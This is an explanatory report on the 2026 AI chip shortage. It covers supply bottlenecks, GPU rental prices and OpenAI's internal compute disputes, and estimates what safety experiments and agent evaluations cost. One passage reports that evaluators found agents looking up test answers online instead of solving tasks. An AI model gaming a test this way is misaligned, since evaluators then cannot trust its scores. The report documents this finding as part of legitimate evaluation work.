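# Competition for AI chips and its effect on AI safety research

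## What AI chips are used for and why they run short

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that can do many multiplications and additions at once. AI models consist of huge numbers of these operations, which can run in parallel because they do not depend on one another. Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, from the American company Nvidia. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images (Vipra and Myers West, *Computational Power and AI*, 2023), but the same parallel design also suits neural networks. People in the field call computing capacity "compute" and measure it in chips, money, arithmetic operations or GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU for one hour, so ten GPUs for a day make 240 GPU-hours. Renters normally pay for each hour whether or not the chip is busy.

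Training is the computation that sets a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer a customer, carry out a task or take a test. One answer costs very little, but a popular product gives hundreds of millions of them, and the total can exceed the cost of training. Developers also need research compute, which is used for experiments and training rather than serving customers. The final training run is only part of it. Vipra and Myers West estimate that this run cost around $50 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and that the whole effort probably cost more than $100 million, because the trial and error beforehand also needed chips.

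Safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable or to measure their dangers, uses the same chips. When chips are scarce, safety research competes with all their other uses.

### One chip, several jobs

Companies can switch the same GPUs between training models and serving customers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, relied on this in 2025 when it projected that the leading companies could keep multiplying their training compute by five each year for another year or two, even if their total stock of chips grew more slowly, by moving a larger fraction of it to training. This flexibility also means that when a company's researchers run an experiment, they usually use GPU time that the company could have sold.

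The swap does not always work, and memory is often the first obstacle. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (anyone may download its weights), has a trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes even in a compressed format. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so four can just hold the model, with little room for the text it is working on. Memory speed also matters, because a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the chips must read the weights from memory again for each token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives estimates for a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips handling requests of about 8,000 tokens. Reading the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds per token, and moving data takes longer than the arithmetic until about 870 people share the rack. A chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory would therefore be slow at writing answers,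 even if it processed prompts quickly.

Training a large model also requires a fast network, because it spreads one calculation over many chips that exchange results at every step. A thousand GPUs in a hundred buildings therefore cannot replace a thousand in one hall with fast links between them.

Contracts and location also limit who can use chips. Nvidia has given $105 billion in credit support to a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). An outside researcher cannot simply rent part of such a site. Location matters because customers notice delay, so it is better to serve them from nearby, and because some data and model weights may not leave a particular country or secure facility.

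### From silicon wafer to data centre

Production starts in a factory (a "fab"), which makes the chip's logic, the part that calculates, on a silicon wafer. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Epoch AI estimates that the wafer work takes place roughly 16 weeks before a finished AI chip ships, so even a factory with spare capacity cannot meet a surge in orders within a month.

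When chip factories (fabs) are full, adding capacity takes years. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach volume production, in remarks that SemiWiki reproduced. He told analysts on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the total is more than five years, including the time to develop the manufacturing process. The company can save a little time by converting older production lines, and it has moved up the start of its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027. Another fab in Tainan, for the same 3-nanometre generation of chips, should start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*.

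The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic in 2025 and could get more by outbidding the makers of phone and PC chips, so wafers were not the tightest constraint that year. Epoch AI expects there to be less left to bid for as Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to the 3-nanometre process (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). In October 2026, TSMC's Wei still described the gap between AI supply and demand as large (聯合新聞網, *台積：獲利能力沒上限*, 2026).

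Packaging comes next, about eight weeks before shipment. TSMC places the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a technique it calls CoWoS. Packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025 but has since eased. According to industry figures cited in techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026), TSMC's shortfall should narrow from about 20% in early 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand* describes packaging as "significantly tighter" than wafer fabrication. The two accounts are compatible, because packaging can be scarcer than wafers but less scarce than memory.

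Memory is where most of the 2026 evidence points. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the logic and feed it data at great speed, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply it. Epoch AI found all three effectively sold out in May 2026 and expected the bottleneck to last through 2027. The manufacturers have since named later dates:

- SK Hynix expects a shortage until 2030 and has already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. One of its new plants, at a cost of $13 billion, will open only in 2030, as Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) reports.
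- Samsung has sold its entire HBM output for 2027 and thinks the gap could stay wide until at least 2028, according to *Cursa pentru inteligență artificială golește fabricile de cipuri* (2026).

These forecasts come from sellers, who benefit when customers believe the shortage will last and sign long contracts at high prices. Stronger evidence comes from buyers. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, which the company attributed mainly to multiyear memory purchases. Nvidia would be unlikely to commit that much money to parts it expected to find easily later. Memory makers also have a reason to want signed contracts before they build, since today's investment could end in overcapacity, a risk that *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises.

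A finished chip still needs a building, cooling and electricity. These are Epoch AI's 2025 estimates of the waits, from the smallest purchase to the largest:

| What the AI company has to do | Size of its investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
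| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade an existing fab | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced fab | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Build times vary widely around these figures. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch AI gives Meta's Hyperion site four to five years. It is also unclear how much buildings and power limit supply in late 2026. Ganglani reports that investors worry about continued bottlenecks in data-centre construction. However, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44%* (2026), TSMC sent teams to the United States to look at building sites and power supply, and Wei was satisfied that the cloud companies were ready. TSMC has good reason to check, since its fabs would sit idle if customers could not plug the chips in, but it was also defending a record investment budget to its shareholders.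 Most likely, memory limits the total number of accelerators, while construction and power delay particular sites.

Safety researchers mostly fall under the first row of the table. The "almost none" in that row holds only while some cloud company has a chip available.

### What safety researchers need from the chips

Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator may put thousands of questions to a model, or give it tools and a task that takes hours, and then score the results. This takes inference, so the evaluator either pays a company for access to its model over the internet or runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs. Each token takes more chip time to produce when the input is longer. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips (Nvidia's generation before Rubin) in the world at the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second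 when each request came with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million when it came with 128,000. Tests in which a model works through a long task with tools tend to have long inputs, which makes them more expensive to run.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation. A researcher records the network's intermediate values, called activations, and may alter some of them to see how the output changes. This requires access to the weights, or at least the activations, but commercial access to a closed model normally returns only text. Outside researchers are therefore limited to open-weight models, even if they have a generous budget, unless a company gives them further access. The chips must have enough memory to hold the model, and they often sit idle while the researcher thinks about the last result, so the work looks wasteful to anyone managing a busy cluster.

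In a training experiment, researchers train or retrain a model to find out what changes its behaviour. For instance, they might deliberately give a model a hidden bad habit and then check whether a safety technique removes it. Small experiments fit on a single server, but large ones need many chips at once, and a fair comparison between two techniques takes several runs of each. As an example of the upper end, Epoch AI estimates that 1,000 H100s (an older Nvidia chip still in wide use) running for two months do about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the same order of magnitude as the training of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. GPU-hours can be a misleading measure of what an experiment needs. A thousand GPUs for one day and eight GPUs for 125 days both come to 24,000 GPU-hours, but the eight GPUs are useless if the model does not fit on them or the answer is due next month.

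### Four ways to share out too few chips

The most visible way is price. Suppose a researcher wants eight GPUs, the usual number in one server, for two weeks:

8 GPUs × 14 days × 24 hours = 2,688 GPU-hours

Nebius, a company that rents out GPUs, charges $4.50 an hour for an H100 from 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At that rate, renting eight H100s for two weeks costs $12,096. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300s, at $9.50 an hour each, would cost $25,536. These are on-demand rates, for customers who make no commitment. The market as a whole was cheaper in August, when the data firm Silicon Data put the H100 near $3 an hour, after a rise over the year, as reported in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). At $3, eight H100s would cost about $8,000 for two weeks.

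These sums are modest next to a research salary, but grants come in fixed amounts, often a year or more before the experiment. At Nebius's previous rate of $3.85, the researcher would have budgeted $10,349, which now buys 2,300 GPU-hours, 14% fewer than planned. The researcher can still rent chips, but the study gets fewer repeat runs or a smaller model, and its readers may never learn that a better version was planned.

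Suppliers also ration chips through contract terms, which may rule out a small buyer before price is discussed. In October 2026 a provider in east China offered 128 H100 servers for five years at 84,000 yuan per server per month, or about 645 million yuan in total, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. The researcher in the example needs one such server for half a month. Shorter leases exist, but a provider in north-west China still wanted at least a year, at 87,000 yuan, and a buyer in Beijing was bidding for 16 to 32 servers at once, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*. The five-year customer pays only about 3% less than the one-year customer, so it is mainly the minimum size and term that shut out small projects. Committing early also helps when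 costs rise, as Nvidia is honouring existing orders at the old prices but plans higher ones for its next fiscal year. A university group on a twelve-month grant can rarely commit that early or for that long.

People wait for chips when the price is fixed or there is no charge. University and public clusters usually work this way, with software that starts each job when enough chips become available. Commercial clouds also restrict access. Amazon's at first let customers reserve 512 GPUs for up to two weeks, according to a 2025 account by Epoch AI, and Vipra and Myers West describe cloud customers facing delays for the most powerful GPUs as early as 2023. Waiting especially harms exploratory research, in which each run depends on the result of the last. If ten runs happen one after another and each waits three days for chips, the project loses a month. An evaluator who must report before a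 company releases a model could get the chips after the release. People who test models over the internet are also affected, since companies limit use at busy times. Anthropic, for example, has cut its customers' quotas during peak hours.

Inside a company, managers may divide chips among products, new models and research through a budget rather than by price or an open queue. Microsoft, a large cloud provider, was reportedly rationing access to its own hardware in 2023, as Vipra and Myers West note. These internal decisions are hard to see from outside, but they matter for safety research because the people with full access to the most capable closed models mostly work for the companies that make them. A product team can point to the revenue that more GPUs would bring in, but a safety team usually cannot, and the company gives up more by letting the safety team have chips whenever rental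 prices rise. Managers can also protect safety work by fixing its share of the budget in advance, whatever the market does, though outsiders can check that share only if the company publishes both the figure and the pool of compute it applies to.

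## The 2026 shortage: paying users against research

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. A coding agent, for instance, reads a company's software, changes it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. This work takes many more tokens than answering a question. Over the winter of 2025–26, businesses adopted agents faster than AI companies could add chips to run them.

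OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, handled six billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion in late March 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Usage rose even faster at OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, where weekly tokens quadrupled between January and March, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. Anthropic's annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

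The companies responded by rationing. Google had already limited free use of its Gemini 3 model in November 2025. In March, Anthropic introduced peak-hour limits from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*, but in April its service still went down for around half an hour a day. GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, stopped taking new subscribers for its coding assistant on 20 April.

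These companies were reluctant to raise prices, the usual response to a shortage, because they were competing hard for users. They also could not quickly buy more capacity. The head of one cloud company said that customers had already claimed all the electric power available through 2026. Anthropic's trouble probably also came partly from cautious ordering. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that losing some customers for a while is better than overestimating demand and going bankrupt.

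### What happened to rents

In the first quarter of 2026, rental prices for the H100 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, fell to about 23% below their January levels, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). They then climbed quickly. The data firm Ornn recorded the hourly price of a Blackwell chip rising from $2.75 to $4.08 in the two months to April. The investor Tunguz, using Ornn's index, reported that the B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later.

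That second rise is 114%, but it starts near the low point. If $2.31 was the bottom, the January price was about $3 and the increase since January was closer to 65%. Prices kept rising after that. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* reports that by October the B200 cost 111% more than in January and the H100 54% more, while Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 120% and 35%. Both cite the same Ornn data by way of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so at least one of them probably misreports it.

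Other indices give different levels. Silicon Data had the B200 at just under $5 in January and at $5.50 to $5.80 in August, a rise of less than a fifth, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?*. Ornn's spring figures are spot prices, which are for chips available immediately and tend to swing more than rates in longer contracts. Indices also differ in whether they record asking prices or completed deals. In mid-October the H100 stood at $2.74 an hour in completed transactions but at a median of $3.53 in advertised offers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A university group renting one server probably pays closer to the advertised rate.

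The latest rental prices, for 28 November, are $2.95 for the H100, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the newer B300. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) calls these prices "implied" without naming the index, so they don't show that Ornn's spring spot price had doubled. They are more useful for comparing chips. A B200 cost more than three times as much to rent as an H100, so the shortage was much harder on experiments that needed the B200's larger memory than on those that could run on older hardware.

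Some of the sources for these numbers have a financial interest in them. Ornn builds financial products around GPU prices, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. Still, every index rose over the year, and even the six-year-old A100 rents for more than it did in January, although a chip that old would normally be getting cheaper.

Contract terms also became harder for small customers. Near the end of 2025, CoreWeave, a large cloud company specialising in AI chips, raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one. A three-year contract for eight GPUs covers 210,240 GPU-hours, 78 times as many as a two-week contract for the same number of GPUs. At October's transaction price for the H100, the three-year contract would cost about $576,000.

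According to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*, the exchange companies ICE and CME plan to launch futures on GPU time, which would let a buyer fix a price in advance. This could protect a research grant against rising rental prices, but the researcher would still have to find a company with a chip available to rent.

### Epoch AI's comparison of demand with capacity

In May 2026 Epoch AI tried to work out whether the world's chips could keep up. It started with supply, and imagined that all 3.4 million of the GB200 and GB300 chips (both Blackwell) sold by the end of 2025 did nothing but serve Kimi K2.6, in racks of 72. It then calculated how long a rack needs to answer a batch of users. The rack does arithmetic and moves data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. For B users, each sending 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000, the times for a GB200 rack are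 roughly:

arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds

moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Above about 870 users, arithmetic speed is the limit, and the rack generates 1,000 × B tokens in 1.5 × B milliseconds, or about 670,000 tokens a second. Real racks are slower because chips wait for each other and software adds delays. Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 benchmark runs of a closely related model and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. After correcting for this and making some smaller adjustments, it estimated that a GB200 rack generates 400,000 tokens a second and, with the GB300 racks added, reached its total of 20 billion. It expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold each year as companies install more and better chips.

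Demand is harder to measure. To estimate its growth, Epoch AI used the number of tokens Google processes and an outside estimate of the world total, both of which had grown about tenfold in a year. To estimate its level, Epoch AI looked at software engineers. There are about 30 million of them, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI daily. If all the daily users consumed as much as Meta employees do, or as much as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

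If both growth rates held, demand would gain on capacity by a factor of about 2.9 each year (10 divided by 3.4). Starting from Epoch AI's figures, demand would overtake capacity after these periods:

| Input per request | Capacity (tokens a second) | If demand starts at 200 million | If demand starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | about 5 months |
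| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | about 10 months | already overtaken, eight times over |

Coding agents belong in the lower two rows because their requests average around 25,000 tokens of input and long sessions reach several hundred thousand. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was near or had already begun, and would affect long agent tasks most. It expects the price of large models to rise while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones.

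The estimate is very uncertain, as Epoch AI stresses. The tenfold growth counts tokens from models of every size, while the capacity figure is for one large model. If much of the growth came from small models, the need for chips grew far less than tenfold. Companies also changed their prices during the period and found cheaper ways to run models. The capacity figure leaves out the older and non-Nvidia chips that make up about 60% of the world's AI computing power, which understates capacity. But it also assumes that no Blackwell chip is used for training or experiments, which overstates it. The calculation would not prove a shortage by itself, but its conclusion is believable for the spring of 2026 because rents were rising and several companies were turning customers away in the same months.

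It is less clear whether the shortage will last. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in November that several chipmakers were counting on the same orders from the same few customers, although supply still trailed demand. Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* argues that money and local opposition to data centres had by then replaced equipment and energy as the main limits. CoreWeave's share price nearly halved after 6 October, and the head of Nebius described some sources of capital as "temporarily closed". If specialist cloud companies like these stop expanding, small customers may have fewer places to rent from even while the largest companies keep building.

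### Who went without

Indian start-ups with money to spend were waiting three to four months for GPUs in November 2026, according to Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026). Investors often arrange free cloud credits for young companies, so the price of compute is rarely their problem in the first year. A three-year commitment gets them chips sooner, but few start-ups can predict their needs that far ahead. Larger firms wait too. Juspay, a payments company in Bengaluru, runs about 95% of its AI-assisted coding on open models and GPUs it controls, and one of its founders said suppliers had promised him more chips in three to six months.

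Small buyers were in a similar position in 2023, after ChatGPT set off the first rush for GPUs. According to Deccan Herald's *The desperate hunt for AI boom's most indispensable prize*, waiting lists at cloud companies were sometimes almost a year long, and start-ups and researchers had the most trouble because they lacked the spending power and connections of large firms. Jean Paoli, who ran a small company called Docugami, considered taking GPUs away from research and development to keep his product running. He didn't have to, because a programme of the US government's National Science Foundation gave him access to chips.

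The 2023 and 2026 shortages have different causes. In 2023, companies were rushing to build AI products that mostly did not exist yet. By 2026, those products had paying customers, who competed with the companies' own researchers for chips.

Nvidia, which designs the chips, has this problem too. Bryan Catanzaro leads its applied deep learning research, including the team that builds its open Nemotron models. He told Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*, that his researchers' main complaint was wanting more GPUs, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would answer his requests with "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." This is direct evidence of customers displacing research, although an Nvidia executive may have a commercial interest in telling a reporter that the company's chips are hard to get. Catanzaro said the shortage had pushed his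 team to make its models more efficient. He also said Nemotron had received more support in the previous six months, as colleagues came to see it as important to Nvidia's business. A project with less commercial value would have had a weaker case for that support.

OpenAI closed Sora, its video-generation app, in March 2026, partly to free chips for coding and business products that would run on a forthcoming model code-named Spud. Sora had a research team as well as users, but its closure is mostly an example of OpenAI dropping one product for another that it expected to be worth more. Around the same time, Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, said she spent a lot of time looking for last-minute compute. She also said OpenAI was making "very tough trades" over things it could not pursue, but did not say whether those things were research.

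### The dispute over research at OpenAI

Some of OpenAI's researchers had already complained about their share. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that the company had moved resources away from experimental work and towards the language models behind ChatGPT (*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, carried by The Irish Times in early 2026). Altman had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent tests.

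According to the investigation, researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models often had their requests refused, or received too little compute to show whether an idea worked. A small allocation can be nearly as bad as none, because a team can spend months on an experiment that doesn't settle the question. The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E also felt neglected.

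The best-known departure was Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led work on models' reasoning and left in January after seven years. He wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him said that the leadership rejected his requests for more compute and staff. Others familiar with the dispute said that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing kind of language model was more promising. Pachocki might have refused the requests even if the company had had chips to spare. When a company has too few chips for every project, it is hard to tell afterwards whether it rejected one because the work was unprofitable or because the decision-maker thought it was a bad idea.

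Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the whole account. He said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that staff had started themselves.

Chen and the employees could both be right. "Foundational research" can include enormous experiments on language models, which could take most of the company's compute while researchers with unusual ideas get almost none. Chen gave no figures and did not define the term. The employees were mostly anonymous, and some had left unhappy. Their testimony best supports the claim that there was a shift within research towards work that improves the main models. It does not establish that OpenAI moved chips from research as a whole to ChatGPT's users.

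### Do paying users crowd out research?

The answer depends partly on how much of the world's compute the leading companies hold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the 1.9 gigawatts of data centre power capacity that OpenAI had disclosed into the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. It put the world total at about 16 million H100 equivalents, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to operation. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of that total. The estimates for Google and Meta are particularly rough because those companies also use their chips to choose advertisements and posts, and Google rents many out.

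Most AI chips are outside the leading labs, but that doesn't make them available to researchers. They run recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and much else, and their owners can rent them to the highest bidder, which is increasingly OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's grew about threefold in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power kept growing that much faster than the world's, their share would double in two and a half years. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the year before. Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre from its rival xAI, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. By October, executives were stepping in personally to secure chips, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*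 (2026).

Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the tight supply and of a rise of about 30% in GPU rental prices by May. If that is right, their customers make research more expensive for everyone who rents GPUs. But the two companies also buy chips for research. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* lists newly funded AI labs among the sources of the surge in demand, along with coding agents and open models. A university group that loses a server to one of these new labs may be losing it to other research.

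OpenAI's researchers could have lost share to customers in 2025 and still ended the year with more chips, because the company's total grew so fast. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that roughly $5 billion of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024 went to research and training, and only about $2 billion to serving users. Chen's later claim of a "majority" is similar but much vaguer. OpenAI went from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. If research had 71% of the first figure, in line with the spending estimate, and only 51% of the second, it would still have gone from about 285,000 H100s to 870,000, roughly three times as many. The real shares for 2025 could be quite different, and this calculation doesn't cover 2026, when most of the surge in agents came.

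Researchers can have more chips and still feel short of compute, because each experiment on a larger model needs more of it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has called dividing GPUs among teams "pain and suffering".

In *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*, an opinion column for the technology site TechRadar, Sherman (2026) raises a different objection, that GPUs are being wasted rather than in short supply. Claims like this need care, because companies that sell GPU-sharing software or broker spare capacity win business when managers believe their chips are wasted. (Cloud companies have the opposite interest, since fear of a shortage helps them sell long contracts.) Low use is plausible in ordinary firms, because a company that waited four months for its GPUs has good reason to keep them through a quiet spell if it might wait just as long to get them back. But a headline about enterprise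 GPUs does not describe the data centres of the AI labs, where users were hitting limits. And an outside researcher can't use idle chips behind a bank's security systems unless the bank has both a way and a reason to grant access.

### What the evidence says about safety research

Almost all of this evidence concerns research in general. Tworek wanted to make models learn better, and Catanzaro's teams work on graphics, speech, simulation and Nemotron. Friar named no projects. None of these accounts describes a company cancelling or shrinking a safety experiment because paying users needed the chips.

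The closest case is Andrea Vallone, who led research at OpenAI on how its models should behave and left for Anthropic around the turn of the year. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. That is safety work by most definitions, but nobody in the report says she lacked compute, and more GPUs might not have helped with a conflict between user engagement and mental health.

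Safety teams did not necessarily fare like the researchers who lost out. Employees complained that work outside language models was short of compute, but much safety research is about language models. Some of it, such as making a model follow instructions reliably, also improves the product, and that work may have benefited from the shift. Safety research with no obvious use in the next model is in a weaker position, for the same reason that Tworek's project was, although he could at least promise a more capable system eventually. The shares of compute that companies reported for safety in 2026 are better evidence of how safety teams fared than general complaints about credits.

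The effect is easier to work out for safety researchers who rent their own chips, because they rent on the same market as everyone else. H100 rents rose by 35% to 54% between January and October, so a grant fixed in January bought 26% to 35% fewer GPU-hours by October.

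## What safety experiments cost in compute

Losing a third of their GPU-hours would stop some safety projects and hardly affect others. One 2026 experiment trained small models for half an hour at a time on a single GPU. A set of interpretability tools from Google took about a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model. The compute needed for evaluations varies just as widely, and much of it depends on how long the evaluator lets the model work and how often they repeat each test.

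### How to price an evaluation

When a company charges for access to its model, an evaluation costs:

tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token

A model has no single price per token, because companies charge different rates for the tokens it reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, costs $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allowed Mythos 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. One commentator calculated a cost of $12,500 per attempt by applying the output price to the whole allowance.

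Crosley points out in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this estimate is a ceiling. An agent reads far more than it writes, so the input price gives a better estimate, $2,500. Companies also usually give a large discount on cached input, which the model has already processed. In July 2026 AISI reported paying roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run on each of two models, at least one of them from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series. That is about 85 cents per million tokens, though Opus models also have lower list prices than Mythos.

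The table below assumes an evaluator runs each of 100 tasks ten times. AISI has used the token limits shown, and the last column applies the Mythos input price with no discount.

| Tokens per run | Tokens in total | Cost at $0.85 per million | Cost at $25 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2.5 billion | $2,125 | $62,500 |
| 50 million | 50 billion | $42,500 | $1.25 million |
| 100 million | 100 billion | $85,000 | $2.5 million |

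These sums assume that every run uses its full allowance, but many runs finish or fail early. Under its 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. At $10 each, the 1,000 runs would cost $10,000.

### What evaluators have paid

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account of costs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine tests of AI agents, covering coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 attempts used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. This is $16 per million tokens, almost 20 times AISI's rate, probably in large part because of the choice of models. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the nine, cost $15 per million input tokens in September 2025, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents.

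Most of these tests measure ability rather than danger, and a model's skill at changing airline bookings matters little for safety. The records of what the agents did are more useful. Kapoor and colleagues used another model to help read them and found agents looking up a test's answers online instead of solving the task, and paying for flights with the wrong credit card. An evaluator who looked only at the final scores would have missed this, but using a model to read thousands of long records adds to the token bill.

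Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on a site where people share models and data, collected the costs of many other tests. These are some of them:

| Test | What the model has to do | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that need web searches and reasoning | $8–$2,829 |
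| RE-Bench | Solve seven problems in AI research engineering | $140–$840 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 machine-learning papers | about $9,500 |

The chip shortage directly raises the cost of running RE-Bench, a benchmark from the evaluation organisation METR. The agent gets eight hours and between one and six H100s for each of seven problems, so one pass takes 56 to 336 GPU-hours. That costs $140 to $840 at the table's rate of $2.50 an hour, but would cost $198 to $1,186 at $3.53, the median advertised rate in mid-October 2026.

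Spending more doesn't always give a better result. In one web-browsing test, an agent that cost $1,577 to run completed 40% of the tasks, while another completed 42% for $171. Kapoor and colleagues also found that in most of their comparisons, telling a model to reason for longer made it less accurate.

A single run is also weak evidence, because an agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. In one customer-service test, an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, according to Hugging Face.

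AISI's tests of hacking ability have the same problem. AISI gave each model ten attempts at a 32-step simulated attack called "The Last Ones". A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three times. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals are about 31% to 83% for Mythos and 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5, so the two models could be equally capable. Halving the width of those intervals would take about four times as many attempts. At $85 each, 40 attempts would cost $3,400 per model, which is affordable for a government institute but adds up over many models and tests.

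Older tests were mostly lists of questions, and evaluators found ways to run them with less computing. Hugging Face reports that evaluators could cut the computing for one large set of these tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order, because a few questions accounted for most of the differences between models. For tests of agents, the largest reduction so far is a factor of 2 to 3.5. There is no general way to reduce the computing for tests that require training a model.

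The Hugging Face article promotes a cause, ending with a call for evaluators to share their results in a common format, partly on Hugging Face's own site. But its figures come mostly from published papers and can be checked against them. Many of the token prices date from 2025. The article is most convincing about academics and journalists, for whom $9,500 may exceed a project's whole budget.

### Why longer tasks cost more

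At each step, an agent typically rereads everything that has happened so far, then writes its next action. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the tokens it has read after *n* steps come to:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 500 × *n* × (*n* + 1)

An agent therefore reads 210,000 tokens in a 20-step task and about 20 million in a 200-step task, almost 100 times as many. Caching makes the rereading cheaper, and some agents shorten their records as they go, so real bills rise less steeply. Reasoning models also cost more because they write out long working before each answer. The evaluator pays for that working at the output price, which was five times the input price for both Opus 4.1 and Mythos.

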